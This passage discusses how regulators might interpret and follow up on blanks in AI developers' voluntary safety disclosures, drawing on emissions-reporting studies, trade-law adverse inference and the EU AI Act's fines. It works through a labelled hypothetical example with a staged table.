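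The British and American findings can both be right, because Matthews and colleagues compared total emissions, while Crippa and colleagues compared companies of similar size in the same sector. The same issue will come up when AI developers first have to answer. If developers that stayed silent turn out to have fewer safety staff than those that volunteered answers, they may simply be smaller. A regulator would need to compare them with volunteers of similar size that build similarly capable models.

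#### What the mandate revealed about the volunteers

The British law also changed how the volunteers compared with other companies. In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal ranked them by emissions in 2012, when only volunteers' figures were available, and again in 2013, when everyone's were. Some ranked worse the second time, which suggests that some of the formerly silent companies had lower emissions than they did. The more a volunteer's rank worsened, the more it cut its emissions afterwards. Overall, volunteers cut their emissions by about 12% compared with similar disclosers outside the UK.

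Gaps can therefore make the companies that do answer look better than they are. If an AI developer ranks fifth out of seven volunteers, neither the developer nor its regulator knows where it would rank among all developers.

Volunteers' answers weren't always comparable either. Grewal had to drop 46 of 196 otherwise usable British volunteers, nearly a quarter, because they had changed the method, period or scope of their reporting around the time of the law.

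Other climate research gives similar reasons to check filled boxes as well as empty ones:

- Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, found that many large companies answered CDP's questionnaire between 2006 and 2008 but left out how much they emitted or how they had calculated it.
- Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, describes a study of 724 companies in the S&P 500 index. When companies later revised their published figures, they usually revised them upward.
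- *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* looked at a voluntary emissions register run by the US Department of Energy. Companies could choose what to report, so some reported reductions while their total emissions grew. Those that never joined cut emissions more than those that did.

A regulator can find some gaps by comparing what a company tells different audiences. *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, by Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome, compares the emissions figures that companies gave CDP with those in their corporate reports. Large AI developers now write safety frameworks, system cards, survey replies and Hiroshima reports, so the same comparison would take little more than the time to read them.

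Even mandatory reporting can miss part of a company's activity. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied a US programme that makes some power plants report their emissions. Those plants cut their emission rates by 7%, but owners with plants outside the programme shifted emissions to those plants. An AI developer might similarly report carefully on the models it releases and move its riskier work to models it uses only internally. When a reported risk falls, a regulator should check whether the developer has reduced it or moved it to work that the reports don't cover.

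### When the law lets an authority assume the worst

Given such mixed evidence, an authority cannot treat an answer as bad just because it is blank. Some laws allow it to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing information would have counted against the company. The conditions are strict, and trade law sets them out most clearly.

When the US Department of Commerce investigates whether a foreign producer is selling goods in the US at unfairly low prices, it needs that producer's records of prices and costs. If the producer withholds them, misses the deadline or supplies figures that officials can't verify, the Tariff Act of 1930 requires the department to use the "facts otherwise available", such as figures from the complaint that started the case. The department may choose the available facts that are worst for the producer only if the producer didn't cooperate to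 the best of its ability.

A small producer that never kept the records, says so promptly and offers what it has should get a reasonable estimate. One that has the records and refuses to hand them over can get a damaging estimate, because otherwise a producer with bad figures would do better by hiding them. Index makers give the same reason for counting blanks as zero.

But trade law limits this with protections that an index usually lacks. Officials must tell the producer what is wrong with its answer and, where practicable, give it a chance to correct the problem. If they rely on second-hand information, they should try to confirm it from independent sources. They assume the worst only after asking a clear question that they were entitled to ask and that the producer could have answered.

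#### Why voluntary schemes are different

A blank in a voluntary AI report does not meet the test's first requirement, because the company had no duty to answer. A regulator can fairly use the blank to decide whom to question, but a penalty based on the blank alone would be hard to justify.

In voluntary schemes, legal risk comes mainly from what a company writes. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't break the rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can. If a listed developer writes that "outside experts test our models" when they have tested only one of its five models, investors who lost money might have a case. They probably wouldn't if the developer had written nothing about outside testing, unless another rule required it to disclose the facts.

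Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a blank to a detailed answer that might be slightly wrong, even if the company's practices are good.

#### The EU's power to demand answers

Silence has been much riskier for developers of general-purpose AI models in the EU since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce their duties under the AI Act. The Commission can send a developer a formal request for information, in which it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

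The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring the request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, because 3% would be only €3 million.

A company can answer half of a question on the Hiroshima form and hear nothing more about it, but an equally incomplete answer to a formal request from the Commission could lead to a fine.

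An unanswered request still doesn't prove that the developer lacks the practice. The Commission can say with certainty that the developer failed to answer, and can punish that, but it needs evidence about the risk assessment to establish that the developer also failed to assess a serious risk. Keeping these findings separate protects a developer that did the work but missed a deadline. It also stops a developer from escaping a fine for silence by showing later that its practices were good all along.

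These powers don't apply to everyone who fills in a voluntary questionnaire. A consultancy that advises on AI, or a retailer that uses a supplier's chatbot, isn't a provider of a general-purpose model, so a regulator that wants to know more about them has to use other laws or persuasion.

### An order of follow-up

Most regulators can't inspect every company that leaves a question blank. They can start with the cheapest checks and save the expensive ones for the gaps that remain:

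1. *Check the question.* Confirm that the organiser asked this company this question, and that it applies to the company's products and role. This takes minutes.
2. *Search.* Look in the company's other reports, its website and archived copies of its pages. For an important gap, have two people search separately, or one person and an AI agent. Allow an hour or two.
3. *Ask.* Send the company one narrow question in writing, such as "Who decides whether an AI incident is serious enough to stop a product, and when did they last do so?" Set a deadline, and offer to receive sensitive details in private. This costs a letter and a few weeks of waiting.
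4. *Inspect.* Ask for existing records, interview staff or watch a demonstration. This takes days of skilled work for each company, and often legal powers.

The earlier example of incident processes, extended here with more invented figures, shows what each step adds. Of 100 developers without a process, 40 left the question blank, and so did ten of the 100 with one. Suppose that eight of the 40 have no AI system in use and don't need a process. A search then finds published descriptions for four of the ten that have a process. When the regulator writes to the rest, five of the remaining six with a process describe it, and 12 of the 32 without one admit they have none.

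| Stage | Unexplained blanks from developers with no process | Unexplained blanks from developers with a process | Chance that a blank means no process | What the regulator can fairly publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | 40 | 10 | 80% | "Left the question blank" |
| Question checked | 32 | 10 | 76% | "Left a question blank that applies to it" |
| Search finished | 32 | 6 | 84% | "We found no public evidence of a process" |
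| Deadline for reply passed | 20 | 1 | 95% | "Did not answer a direct question" |
| Inspection finished | 20 | 0 | 100% | "Has no process" |

The regulator now needs to inspect 21 developers instead of 50. The remaining blanks are much stronger evidence than the original ones because most innocent explanations are gone. This holds only if the letter reaches someone who can answer it. Only 26 New York employers replied to Consumer Reports, so not replying to a consumer group was normal and meant little. A regulator's letter would presumably get more replies, and a phone call to confirm that it arrived is worthwhile.

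Regulators should also inspect a few companies at random, including some that gave full answers. Suppose 16 of 20 randomly chosen developers with blanks have no incident process. If 15 of 20 developers with confident answers have none either, the whole industry is weak and a blank reveals little about a particular developer. A regulator that inspected only developers with blanks would mistake this industry-wide weakness for a problem specific to them. With samples this small, finding 16 of 20 is consistent with a true share of about 58% to 92%, so the results can guide the next round of questions but can't support a precise likelihood ratio.

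#### Keeping volunteers

Follow-up questions also take up the companies' time, and a regulator that sent ten to every company could easily double the few hours that a Hiroshima report is meant to take. It makes more sense to follow up on a missing incident process at a developer with millions of users than on a missing watermarking policy at a consultancy.

Harsh readings may also drive companies out of voluntary schemes. A developer might answer 25 of 30 questions and leave five blank for security reasons. If the regulator publishes those blanks as failings, the developer would have looked better had it never reported. If it leaves the next year, which it can do without explanation, the public loses the other 25 answers too. Participation in the Transparency Index halved, which shows how quickly companies can leave, though nobody has shown that strict scoring was the reason.

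A regulator could reduce this risk by saying which responses it treats as worst. It should treat a false answer more severely than a refusal to answer a direct question, and a refusal more severely than a blank it has not yet asked about. It should treat a company that admits it has no process and gives a date for setting one up more favorably than any of these. Otherwise, the 12 developers in the example that told the truth would have done better by ignoring the letter.

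Protecting companies that answer honestly could also help. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered New York employers any protection if they post an audit, so a report that satisfies the city can become evidence in a discrimination case. An AI regulator could promise not to base a penalty solely on a weakness that a company first disclosed in a voluntary report and fixes by an agreed date. The promise shouldn't cover false statements, harm the company has already caused, or a weakness it discloses every year without fixing.

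How strict a regulator can be also depends on what happens when a company leaves the scheme. If a large developer stops filing Hiroshima reports because the Commission reads them closely, the Commission can still send it a formal request and fine it for not answering. A ten-person firm that only builds applications can drop out and may never hear from a regulator again, so a polite second question is likely to get more information from it than publishing a list of the questions it left blank.
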